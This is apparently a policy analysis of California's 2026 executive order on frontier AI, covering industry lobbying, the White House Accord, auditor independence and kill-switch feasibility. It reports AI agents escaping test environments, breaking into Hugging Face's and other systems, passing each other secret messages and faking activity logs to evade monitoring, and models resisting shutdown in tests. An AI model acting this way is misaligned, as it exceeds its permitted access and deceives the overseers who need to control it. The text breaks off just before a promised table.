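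*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office press release announcing the suit, objects to making the public bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The objection concerns testing inside the lab before release, so OpenAI could face it even if it complied with every rule about released models. The independent testing that the November report calls for throughout training and development would cover this stage, and would be more intrusive than an audit of finished products.

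### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

There is only indirect evidence of how the other four companies view the order. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft reportedly agreed with Amodei's call in September, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX took over xAI earlier in the year. None of them is on record about California's order, and an executive could favour a slower pace worldwide without thinking that California should set it.

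Meta was not among the companies whose leaders reportedly backed the slowdown, so there is even less evidence of its position. It is unclear how much of the November report would apply to Microsoft, because that depends on which models it trains itself. Microsoft has more than enough revenue to count as a large developer, but California's duties also depend on training a sufficiently large model, and the company has long sold access to models that OpenAI trained.

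### The White House Accord and its auditors

The companies have been more willing to make commitments to Washington. On 29 September, eleven days after Newsom signed the order, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all kinds of AI, and that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition.

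The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Nvidia's inclusion is a little surprising, since it mainly makes chips and its chief executive had disagreed with the talk of a slowdown in September.

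This is a real step for companies that had made no public commitment on outside evaluation in September. It also undercuts Newsom's claim that Washington leaves them entirely alone, which he made in the Governor of California release on the November report when he accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Still, the Accord differs in several important ways from what California's agency recommends.

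Under the Accord the companies hire the auditors, which leaves in place the conflict of interest that led California's agency to suggest that the state assign them. The timetable makes this worse, because six companies have four weeks to find auditors when few are qualified, and they must choose them a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

An auditor hired in December cannot already be certified by California as an independent verification organization, because the state has until May 2027 to post its criteria. Some of these auditors may qualify later. If California passes a law requiring certified verifiers, a company whose auditor fails to qualify would have to start again with another one or pay for two.

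Under a statute, the state could penalize a company that breaks its word or take away an auditor's license. A voluntary commitment has no penalty of its own, and a company can withdraw from it. Governor-elect Becerra had voluntary commitments in mind when he said that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises", in the statement that the Governor of California reprinted in November.

Voluntary promises can still have some legal force, however. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, a claim that existing consumer law allows. A company that announces an independent audit and then obstructs the auditor could face the same kind of claim. This gives the Accord slightly more force than its text does, at least in states with an attorney general willing to sue, but such a claim would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

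### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, went beyond auditing and proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two executives said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reported the proposal and their statement in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

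This takes up the second step of Amodei's September plan, the agreement between companies, and adds a suggestion about what they might actually measure.

The suggested yardstick, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that really did come next:

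perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a floor on perplexity. A lab would need to show adequate safeguards before training a model below that floor.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that takes little computation and tends to fall as models improve. An outside verifier could check it much more easily than a claim that a model is "safe". The labs would have to agree on the test passage and on how to count fragments of words, since both affect the result, but these problems are manageable.

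Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. Kaplan also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that relying on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

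The third objection is the most serious. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the perplexity floor could keep improving its model this way and stay within the limit. The rule would shift labs' work toward training that it does not measure. Kaplan's objection does not rule out agreed limits, but it suggests that they would need a wider set of tests, which would be harder to agree on and verify.

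Both companies were discussing an agreement among labs, whereas the state would impose California's proposed cap. OpenAI would limit how capable a model may become, whatever the method, while California would limit the use of AI to design its successors. A lab could breach California's cap with a fairly modest model that had designed its own replacement, or exceed OpenAI's limit with human engineers doing all the design.

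OpenAI's proposal also depends on someone deciding when a lab has "adequate safeguards". Under the November report, the state would set the baseline and licensed outsiders would test companies against it. In an agreement among competitors, the labs themselves or evaluators they had chosen could decide. A lab that disagreed with the decision could leave the agreement, unless a government had made it binding.

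## Responses from industry groups, market advocates and the White House

Trade associations for technology companies have lobbied hard against California's plans for AI auditors, but most of their known objections predate the order. No statement on the order has been found from TechNet, a network of technology executives, or from Chamber of Progress, a centre-left industry group. What such groups told legislators about SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws that the order speeds up, is the best available guide to how they will treat next year's bills.

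In the table, "not established" means it is unclear whether a group took a position. It is also unclear how these groups responded to the November report.

| Group | On the September order | On SB 813 (verification organizations) | On AB 1405 (auditor registry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | None found | Opposed the 2025 version | Not established |
| TechNet | None found | Opposed in 2025 and July 2026 | Signed a joint letter of opposition |
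| California Chamber of Commerce | Not established | Opposed in 2025; "oppose unless amended" in July 2026 | Signed the joint letter |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Not established | Not established | Signed the joint letter |
| Business Software Alliance | Not established | Opposed, 25 August 2026 | Opposed, 14 August 2025 |
| NetChoice | Not established | Not established | Not established |
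| Andreessen Horowitz | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, urged President Trump to restrict state AI laws and celebrated when he signed an order to that end in December 2025, according to CalMatters' *Trump’s new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard*.

### Lobbying on the auditor laws

SB 813 changed so much between 2025 and 2026 that a group's opposition to one version is weak evidence of its position on the next. The 2025 bill would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed it, as did lawyers for injured consumers, according to a 2025 Senate committee analysis. The lawyers objected to the legal protection, while TechNet objected to the new certifying bodies. It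 preferred established ones such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and worried that industry would have too little say.

By July 2026 the bill no longer included the legal protection and instead created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. CalChamber objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public notice and comment. Both points appear in the California Assembly's committee analysis of the bill. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards, and made clear that no company had to hire a verification organization. The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

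The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed those amendments in a letter of 25 August but still opposed the bill. It called state certification of verifiers premature because the Legislature had not yet decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what an audit should examine. It also objected that the bill did not require verifiers to have minimum experience or recognised accreditation. Instead, it proposed that companies carry out their own risk-management programmes and impact assessments. This adds little for frontier developers, since SB 53 already requires the large ones to manage their own risks and California is now deciding who should check the results.

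CalChamber, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA made a related complaint in their joint letter on AB 1405. They said the AI auditing field barely existed and had no audit standards or rules of conduct for auditors. An earlier coalition that included CalChamber and TechCA had called the bill "premature and fundamentally flawed", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the 2025 version.

Taken together, these objections are circular, since they would have California wait for qualified auditors before requiring audits, and wait for an audit requirement before it starts qualifying auditors. The Assembly committee sensibly concluded from the joint letter that the state first needed a framework for deciding who may audit. In 2025 the California Assembly had replied less convincingly, by pointing to firms that already audit AI, largely because of a New York City law on hiring software. That reply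 was weaker because checking a hiring tool for bias is poor preparation for finding out whether a frontier model can escape from its test environment.

The order makes the complaint about timing more pressing because it sets the main deadline eight months earlier. SB 813 had given the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the system for verification organizations. The November report would undo much of what the industry gained in August by bringing back state-written standards and having independent bodies test companies against them. Groups that opposed the weaker law will probably oppose a stronger version too, although none has said so yet.

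The Business Software Alliance's letter opposing California's SB 813 does not show that OpenAI, one of its members, opposes mandatory audits of frontier models. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Three months later, the Alliance was opposing SB 813, which required no audits. The two positions may be compatible, because SB 813 covers AI systems of every kind, whereas the Illinois law covers only frontier developers.

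### A patchwork of state rules

TechNet's main argument in July was that a separate Californian system would add to a "growing patchwork". Ohio was considering a bill on independent verification organizations and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme, each with its own assumptions. A company that operates nationwide could face several sets of best practices, some of them technically incompatible, with no clear gain in safety.

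Part of TechNet's case against SB 813 was weak when it was made. TechNet warned that the bill would duplicate audit rules for frontier models in two other California bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, but the Assembly analysis describes both as bills on companion chatbots. TechNet also objected to a state definition of what "substantially exceeds compliance", but the August amendments removed the standards that definition was part of.

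The November report strengthens the argument for a federal decision-maker. If California ordered a company to shut down a dangerous model, switching it off only for Californians would hardly contain the danger. California's emergency decision would therefore also cut off users in the other 49 states, whose officials might judge the danger differently. This is a better reason to want a federal decision-maker than the inconvenience of duplicate paperwork.

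Defenders of state laws argue that one demanding state can produce a fair amount of uniformity by itself, and Axios expected AI companies to treat California's rules as a de facto national standard. Other states also copy California. Illinois's law, for example, largely mirrors SB 53 and adds audits.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, safety and consumer groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Congress to set minimum rules that states may exceed (ARI, 2026). Newsom also wants Congress to treat California's rules as at least a minimum. A federal minimum would not satisfy TechNet, because state rules could still differ above it, but it would prevent a weak federal law from overriding stronger rules in California.

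The patchwork argument is much stronger if a federal standard is coming. A week after the order, Nix (2026) reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that there was little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. But in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Under it, a federal centre would license independent verification organizations, and large frontier developers would have to retain one. SB 813 uses the same concept, so Congress could eventually adopt California's approach but put the federal government in charge of it instead of the state.

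Chamber of Progress has asked Congress to set AI safety standards. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that the group hoped for more attention to consumer protection and access to technology once Democrats take the majority in January. It is unclear whether the group wants federal standards to replace state laws or set a minimum that states can exceed. According to the California Assembly, it opposed SB 53 outright in 2025, while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet took the milder "oppose unless amended" position. Its opposition is consistent with wanting federal standards to replace state laws, but does not prove it.

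### Cost to smaller firms

The clearest statement of the cost argument is CalChamber's opposition to a different bill, AB 1018, on automated decision systems. In August 2025, CalChamber called the bill a "cost driver" for every industry in the state, "from small business to large" (CalChamber, 2025). It had led a coalition making the same case in April. AB 1018 would require developers of software used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, to pay for third-party audits, so it could affect many ordinary companies.

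The order's proposals on embedded verifiers would affect very few companies, because they concern large frontier developers. Illinois sets its threshold at more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would not have to admit an auditor. The November report would also count companies that spend heavily on AI research but earn little. Though their revenue is low, these companies are not otherwise small.

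The Business Software Alliance pointed out in August that costs could still reach smaller firms through the courts. Under the version of SB 813 it was discussing, an audit of an AI system under an identified standard would be relevant in a lawsuit over harm the system caused. Firms might therefore buy audits to protect themselves in court, which a small firm would find harder to afford than Microsoft would. The Alliance proposed stating in the law that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence or fault.

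### Losing ground to China

Industry groups have tended to make this argument in terms of American leadership. In August 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) urged Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other bills, warning that they would put California's and the country's "global AI leadership in jeopardy". Trump made a similar argument when he signed his December 2025 order, saying that complying with many states' laws threatened America's advantage over other nations, and in November 2026 he specifically named China.

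Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, and a year later most of the world's top private AI companies were still in California, according to his September order. This is only mild evidence against the warning, because the law had been in force for less than nine months and where companies have their offices is a crude measure of who leads in technology.

The argument's strength depends on the proposal. Reporting an incident within 48 hours takes some staff time but need not delay the next model. Auditors inside a lab would slow it down only if the company had to wait for their approval. The argument is stronger against a cap on recursive self-improvement, because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors and Chinese developers would be free to let them. Amodei's September plan relied on agreements between companies and between governments to deal with this problem, and California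 can do only a small part of that.

### Rule by executive order

The free-market think tank R Street made an early version of this objection in the spring, in response to Newsom's March order on state purchasing. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) described the March order as an effort to explore stronger standards for AI companies that sell to the state. R Street thought the order gave officials far too much discretion. Vendors would have to certify their policies on "harmful bias" and "human autonomy", among other things, but the order did not define those terms, set a passing threshold or provide an appeal.

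R Street also accused Newsom of contradicting himself. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said AI regulation needed "empirical evidence and science". The March order had none of the committee hearings, public testimony or floor votes that the bill went through.

The charge applies less to the September order, which only asks for a study and leaves any new law to the Legislature. Wright (2026), in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*, quoted Newsom's promise to proceed "thoughtfully but with urgent velocity". The evidence has also grown since 2024, because models have escaped from tests and attacked a real company.

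Some of R Street's criticism still applies. Newsom again left the central term undefined, this time "kill switch", and two months is a short time to study whether one would work. The objection would apply more strongly to the further order he announced on 1 December. If state agencies start administrative work on laws the Legislature has not yet passed, they will be making choices that legislators have had no chance to debate.

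### The White House

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay and four days before Newsom's order, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In the headline of another story, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), the Associated Press described Trump and Congress as "not rushing to act" on tech executives' requests for regulation.

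It is not established whether the White House ever responded directly to the September order. When Newsom named his expert advisers on 23 September, he accused Trump of "superficial solutions to vast, complex problems" (Newsroom America, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). Six days later Trump signed his voluntary accord with AI companies, but no known statement connects it to California.

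The White House came closest to a direct response in April, when Axios asked about the March order. An official said the administration was "proud" of its own AI framework and "happy to engage with legislation that is consistent with the framework". That framework, published in March, asks Congress to preempt nearly all state AI laws, replacing them with federal law. Much of the November report would not meet the official's condition of being consistent with the framework.

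Trump's main tool against state AI laws is the executive order he signed on 11 December 2025. According to CalMatters, it directs the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to challenge these laws. It calls for a model federal law that would override the states except in a few areas, such as children's safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. It also directs federal agencies to explore withholding grants from states that keep regulating AI. California could lose up to $1.8 billion in broadband money, much of it already committed to projects that should connect more than 300,000 people.

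An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. California has only recommendations for now, so the department would have nothing to sue over until a bill passed. A law letting California shut down a model used across the country would be an obvious target, and none of the named exceptions clearly covers it. Withholding grants could do harm sooner, and it would hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. James Steyer of Common Sense Media accused Trump of "holding critical broadband funding hostage", according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. In the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), Newsom said that Trump and his AI adviser David Sacks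 were "running a con".

Only Congress can preempt state laws wholesale, and it declined to do so twice in 2025. Republicans first proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which failed partly because of worries that it would have overridden state laws protecting musicians and children. A second attempt failed the week before Trump signed his order. Democrats are about to take the majority, so a third attempt would need their votes.

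Trump's tone became milder in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, the day after California published its recommendations, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He was not talking about California, but given his opposition to robust regulation, he is unlikely to welcome a state power to shut down models.

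### Election money

Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, spent more than $3 million supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a San Francisco seat in Congress. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group in February 2026. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that the group receives substantial funding from Anthropic and that Wiener's opponents criticised its support for him. Wiener answered that he had earned the support by getting AI rules through a legislature before any other American lawmaker did. That is a plausible reason for the group to choose him, but it does not explain why an AI company should be paying to elect its regulators.

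Leading the Future, the industry's largest known political fund on the other side, started with five times as much. The network of committees, which prefers one national AI policy to separate state laws, had more than $100 million in commitments when it began in August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Brockman was funding opposition to strict state rules about a year before he and Altman proposed that labs agree on limits to AI. These positions are consistent if he objects only to states setting the limits.

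These sums are early commitments, not final spending, and they do not show how much anyone spent against Wiener. Some groups without corporate backing threatened to mobilise voters. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* on 7 October that Guardrails Action had warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation.

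Meta's money may matter more for the November proposals because it went to state politics. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races through several committees, including one for California. That committee was set up to influence the legislators who will vote on any bill that comes out of the report.

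## Responses from Scott Wiener, safety groups and auditors

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, says California acted too late. His best evidence is that state officials read SB 53 as not requiring OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Industry groups, by contrast, told the state that it was too early to regulate AI auditors.

### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

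On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local described the hearing in a 9 September article, nine days before Newsom signed the order. A spokesperson for the office told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but here an AI company had lost control of its own models, which is one of the dangers SB 53 addresses.

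SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury | No deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Damage far below the threshold |
| Loss of control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no deaths or injuries |
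| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, summarises it as injury to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage.

The third row shows the gap most clearly. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the words "causing death or bodily injury" excluded the attack. Late changes to the bill had narrowed the definition. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm, and the San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that lawmakers had weakened a duty to report hacking. The state needs to hear about dangerous behaviour before it injures someone, and the amended wording largely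 prevents that, although a small state office has good reason not to want a report on every malfunction.

The deception category comes closest to covering the attack. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found in an independent report that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and this one measured hacking ability. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, though Amodei thought it did. In the reported remark, Snow does not explain which part of the definition the attack failed to meet, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that SB 53 already covered it.

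The wider definition in the order's fourth proposal would settle the question, and the November report also backs a wider definition, but the result will depend on the words legislators choose. The simplest change would be to delete "causing death or bodily injury" from the third category. The category would then cover the Hugging Face attack, along with minor cases in which an agent briefly exceeded its permissions. If OpenAI lost control of agents as often as the attorney general's lawsuit alleges, the state could receive a lot of reports.

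Legislators could instead require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. This would cover the Hugging Face incident, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters tied to OpenAI's agents. It would not cover an agent that escaped from its test environment but stayed inside the developer's own network. Reports of such near misses would probably be the most useful to the state, because there is still time to act.

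A wider definition might have helped before the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. If that activity had counted as a loss of control, the state could have been warned by early June under the November report's 48-hour deadline. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the problem and reported it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot easily check compliance because incident reports are exempt from the public-records act.

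Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and the order began such an update nine days later. Mission Local also reports that since the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have publicly called for strengthening SB 53. This is more support for state regulation than Altman gave in his September post on slowing AI development. Their call suggests that a wider incident definition may be among the easier proposals to pass.

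### Wiener before and after the election

Wiener, AI safety experts and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that blocking SB 1047 had been a mistake. Wiener was criticizing the 2024 veto, not the later narrowing of SB 53, which was his own compromise. He said critics had dismissed the risks he warned about as science fiction, and added, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong."

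He also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the bill's text supports him. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, for example because a model acted on its own or a developer's controls failed badly. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. Reporting an attack does not prevent it, so the argument that SB 1047 would have prevented this one depends on the bill's other requirements, such as annual outside audits, and can't be tested now. The former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

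As recently as February 2026, Wiener said that SB 53, which he had managed to pass, would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If Congress had taken his advice, it would also have copied the gap in the law's definition of an incident.

Wiener has made no known statement on the September order or the November report. On 3 September, before the order, he joined other lawmakers in calling on frontier companies to slow down. He did not ask for a complete pause, saying that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and alter many open models, some developed abroad.

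After winning a seat in Congress in November, Wiener gave a fuller account of his views in an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by Newsroom America. He supported a kill switch requirement, testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a strong federal regulator. He opposed broad preemption of state AI laws because he sees states as laboratories for policy. These positions overlap heavily with the order's proposals, so he probably agrees with much of it. But he was describing what he wants from Congress, and a federal kill switch requirement would not necessarily give California any shutdown authority.

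Wiener also said "We need to slow this down" when discussing recursive self-improvement, which the November report would let California cap. He was reacting to a METR report that many people read as evidence that Anthropic had already achieved it. The interview summary uses the term for AI that meaningfully contributes to its own advancement, a much looser definition than the one from Newsom's office. A cap based on the official definition might therefore do little to slow the current pace that worries Wiener.

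His election also means that someone else will have to carry California's next frontier AI bill. In Washington he can oppose federal preemption, which could override whatever the state passes. He said he was only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress will regulate AI.

### Safety and public-interest groups

The clearest support from this side came after the November report set out detailed proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates backed the recommendations. Named supporters include Charlie Bullock of LawAI and AVERI, an audit nonprofit that could be expected to support a report that would require more audits.

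Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that if SB 1047 had become law, California could already have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent loss-of-control incidents. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, also called the bill's veto a mistake and said that in national security "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do".

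Calvin and Bores spoke nine days before the order and were criticising the veto, so neither was calling the order too weak. We found no safety group that has called it too weak. But their argument also applies to the order, because it started a two-month study of audits and a kill switch that the Legislature had already approved in 2024, and any resulting law may not take effect until 2028.

Some critics want binding limits on AI development and think that evaluations can get in the way of them. Their case predates the order. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from experts' disagreement about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, when the most dangerous systems might arrive and how to make them safe. It concludes that companies should not be allowed to pursue research that risks killing everyone until people understand the danger, and that a company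 wanting to continue should have to prove its work safe.

Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* similarly argues that outside evaluations can shift the burden of proof. It says these evaluations give the impression that someone is checking the companies, while in practice outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous. The essay adds that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone is required to act on it.

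A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replied that AI regulations do exist and that evaluators' work often helped pass them. California offers some support for this, since the Hugging Face attack was one of the main reasons for the order and METR's findings gave legislators a detailed public account of what the agents did.

The November report partly addresses these critics' concerns. Its proposals would set state standards for companies and let California shut down a model, so an auditor's warning could have consequences. But the state would not be required to act on the warning, and companies could keep building more capable models during audits. The proposal closest to a limit on development is a cap on recursive self-improvement, which supporters of a pause would presumably want set low. The report does not propose a complete pause, which Senator Bernie Sanders and others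 have called for, according to Mission Local.

The positions of several other groups on the order and the November report are not established. These groups include Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored SB 53 with Encode; the Center for AI Safety; and the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Common Sense Media's position is not established either, although it joined the September letter asking Congress for minimum rules.

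### How independent are the auditors?

In a Carnegie Endowment survey this spring, before the summer's attacks, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced AI models. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), another republished CalMatters story, reports this finding and says that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. So a good part of the profession wants rules for itself, which weakens the industry complaint that California is imposing standards on a field that is not ready for them.

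Rif Saurous of METR told the October Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" because they want to keep working with the labs, according to testimony quoted by Lost Coast Outpost. Evaluators had told Bauer-Kahan much the same, saying they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

A lab can put pressure on an evaluator without threatening it, because everyone involved knows that the lab decides whether to invite the evaluator back. The evaluator can keep the lab happy without lying, by agreeing to a narrower question or wording a finding more gently, and readers of the published report may never know what is missing.

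The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a lab can control what outside investigators examine. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At its request, the investigators agreed not to look into how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. Calvin thought they "did a good job" but said their report hardly covered OpenAI's organisational failures. To their credit, the investigators disclosed these limits. They may have judged that a restricted investigation was better than none, which was probably the choice they faced, since OpenAI had no legal duty to admit them.

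METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR is well placed to provide that information, but only as far as the labs allow.

### Should the state assign the auditors?

The November report suggests that California consider assigning auditors to companies. A lab could then no longer drop an auditor for a harsh report, which would remove the pressure Saurous described. But assignment would not have solved the other problem in the Hugging Face investigation, because an auditor chosen by the state could still have received only 18 days of records unless the law also gave it a right to see the rest.

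Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that assigning auditors can work. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions.

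The Gujarat reform changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them, whereas California's report leaves the Legislature to decide who pays. If the state assigns an auditor but the company pays, the auditor may still worry about getting paid, although a fixed fee would help. Rechecking an AI audit would also be harder than measuring a chimney's smoke again and comparing the numbers, because two competent teams could test the same model and reasonably disagree about how dangerous it is.

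No objection specifically to having the state assign auditors has been found, but critics of AI auditing in general have raised problems that would affect it. The most serious is the shortage of expertise. If only a few organizations can investigate a frontier model, the state will assign the same ones that labs hire now. Most will have worked with a lab before, and some will hope to again. California could exclude any auditor with recent ties to the company under review, but a strict rule might leave no qualified auditors.

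Having few qualified auditors would also weaken the state's proposed power to revoke an auditor's license. If only three could do the work, officials might hesitate to revoke a license, just as an auditor hesitates to offend a lab.

The state would also need its own expertise to match auditors with models and judge the auditors' work. Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which may make both tasks difficult. A company that picks its own auditor at least knows which parts of its system are new, whereas a state official might send biological weapons specialists to examine a model whose main danger is hacking. Audit fees could also fund training and state specialists, but neither would be ready quickly.

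Assigning auditors could also draw the state into an argument about their beliefs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some outside evaluators have faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. Critics can blame a lab for hiring such an evaluator, but if California assigned one, a company could accuse the state of sending in a political opponent. Random assignment from a list of licensed auditors, as in Gujarat, would make that accusation harder to support, but it needs a longer list than California is likely to have in 2027.

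## Whether a kill switch can work

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but someone must be able to stop it. Newsom's order asked whether a kill switch was technically feasible. Five days later, Kay (2026) warned in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that it might not be. The story, published by the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS, featured researchers at the University of California San Diego who study deceptive behaviour in AI. Deception makes a switch harder to use, because people are less likely to stop a model that seems to be behaving well. Some models have also resisted shutdown in researchers' tests, so a switch should work even if the model resists.

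Two lecturers at the University of California, Los Angeles, were more hopeful in *Gavin Newsom’s executive order increases AI oversight, proposes ‘kill switch’* (2026), a 9 October story in the student newspaper Daily Bruin. Sanford Williams, who teaches law, called the switch a promising step that might limit the damage from new technology, though he wants the federal government to regulate AI. Ajwang Rading, who teaches public policy, said regulation could help people keep control of powerful models and that there was still time to add safety measures. Neither comment covers the engineering, which depends on what the switch is supposed to stop.

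### Four kinds of shutdown

A model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Any kill switch therefore has to stop particular computers from running the file. The phrase can mean at least four things:

- cutting off customers' access to a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls and answers requests over the internet;
- stopping a training run, in which the developer is still producing or improving the model;
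- stopping the copies that the company uses internally, for research or testing;
- disabling copies that other people hold.

The table tests each meaning on three cases.

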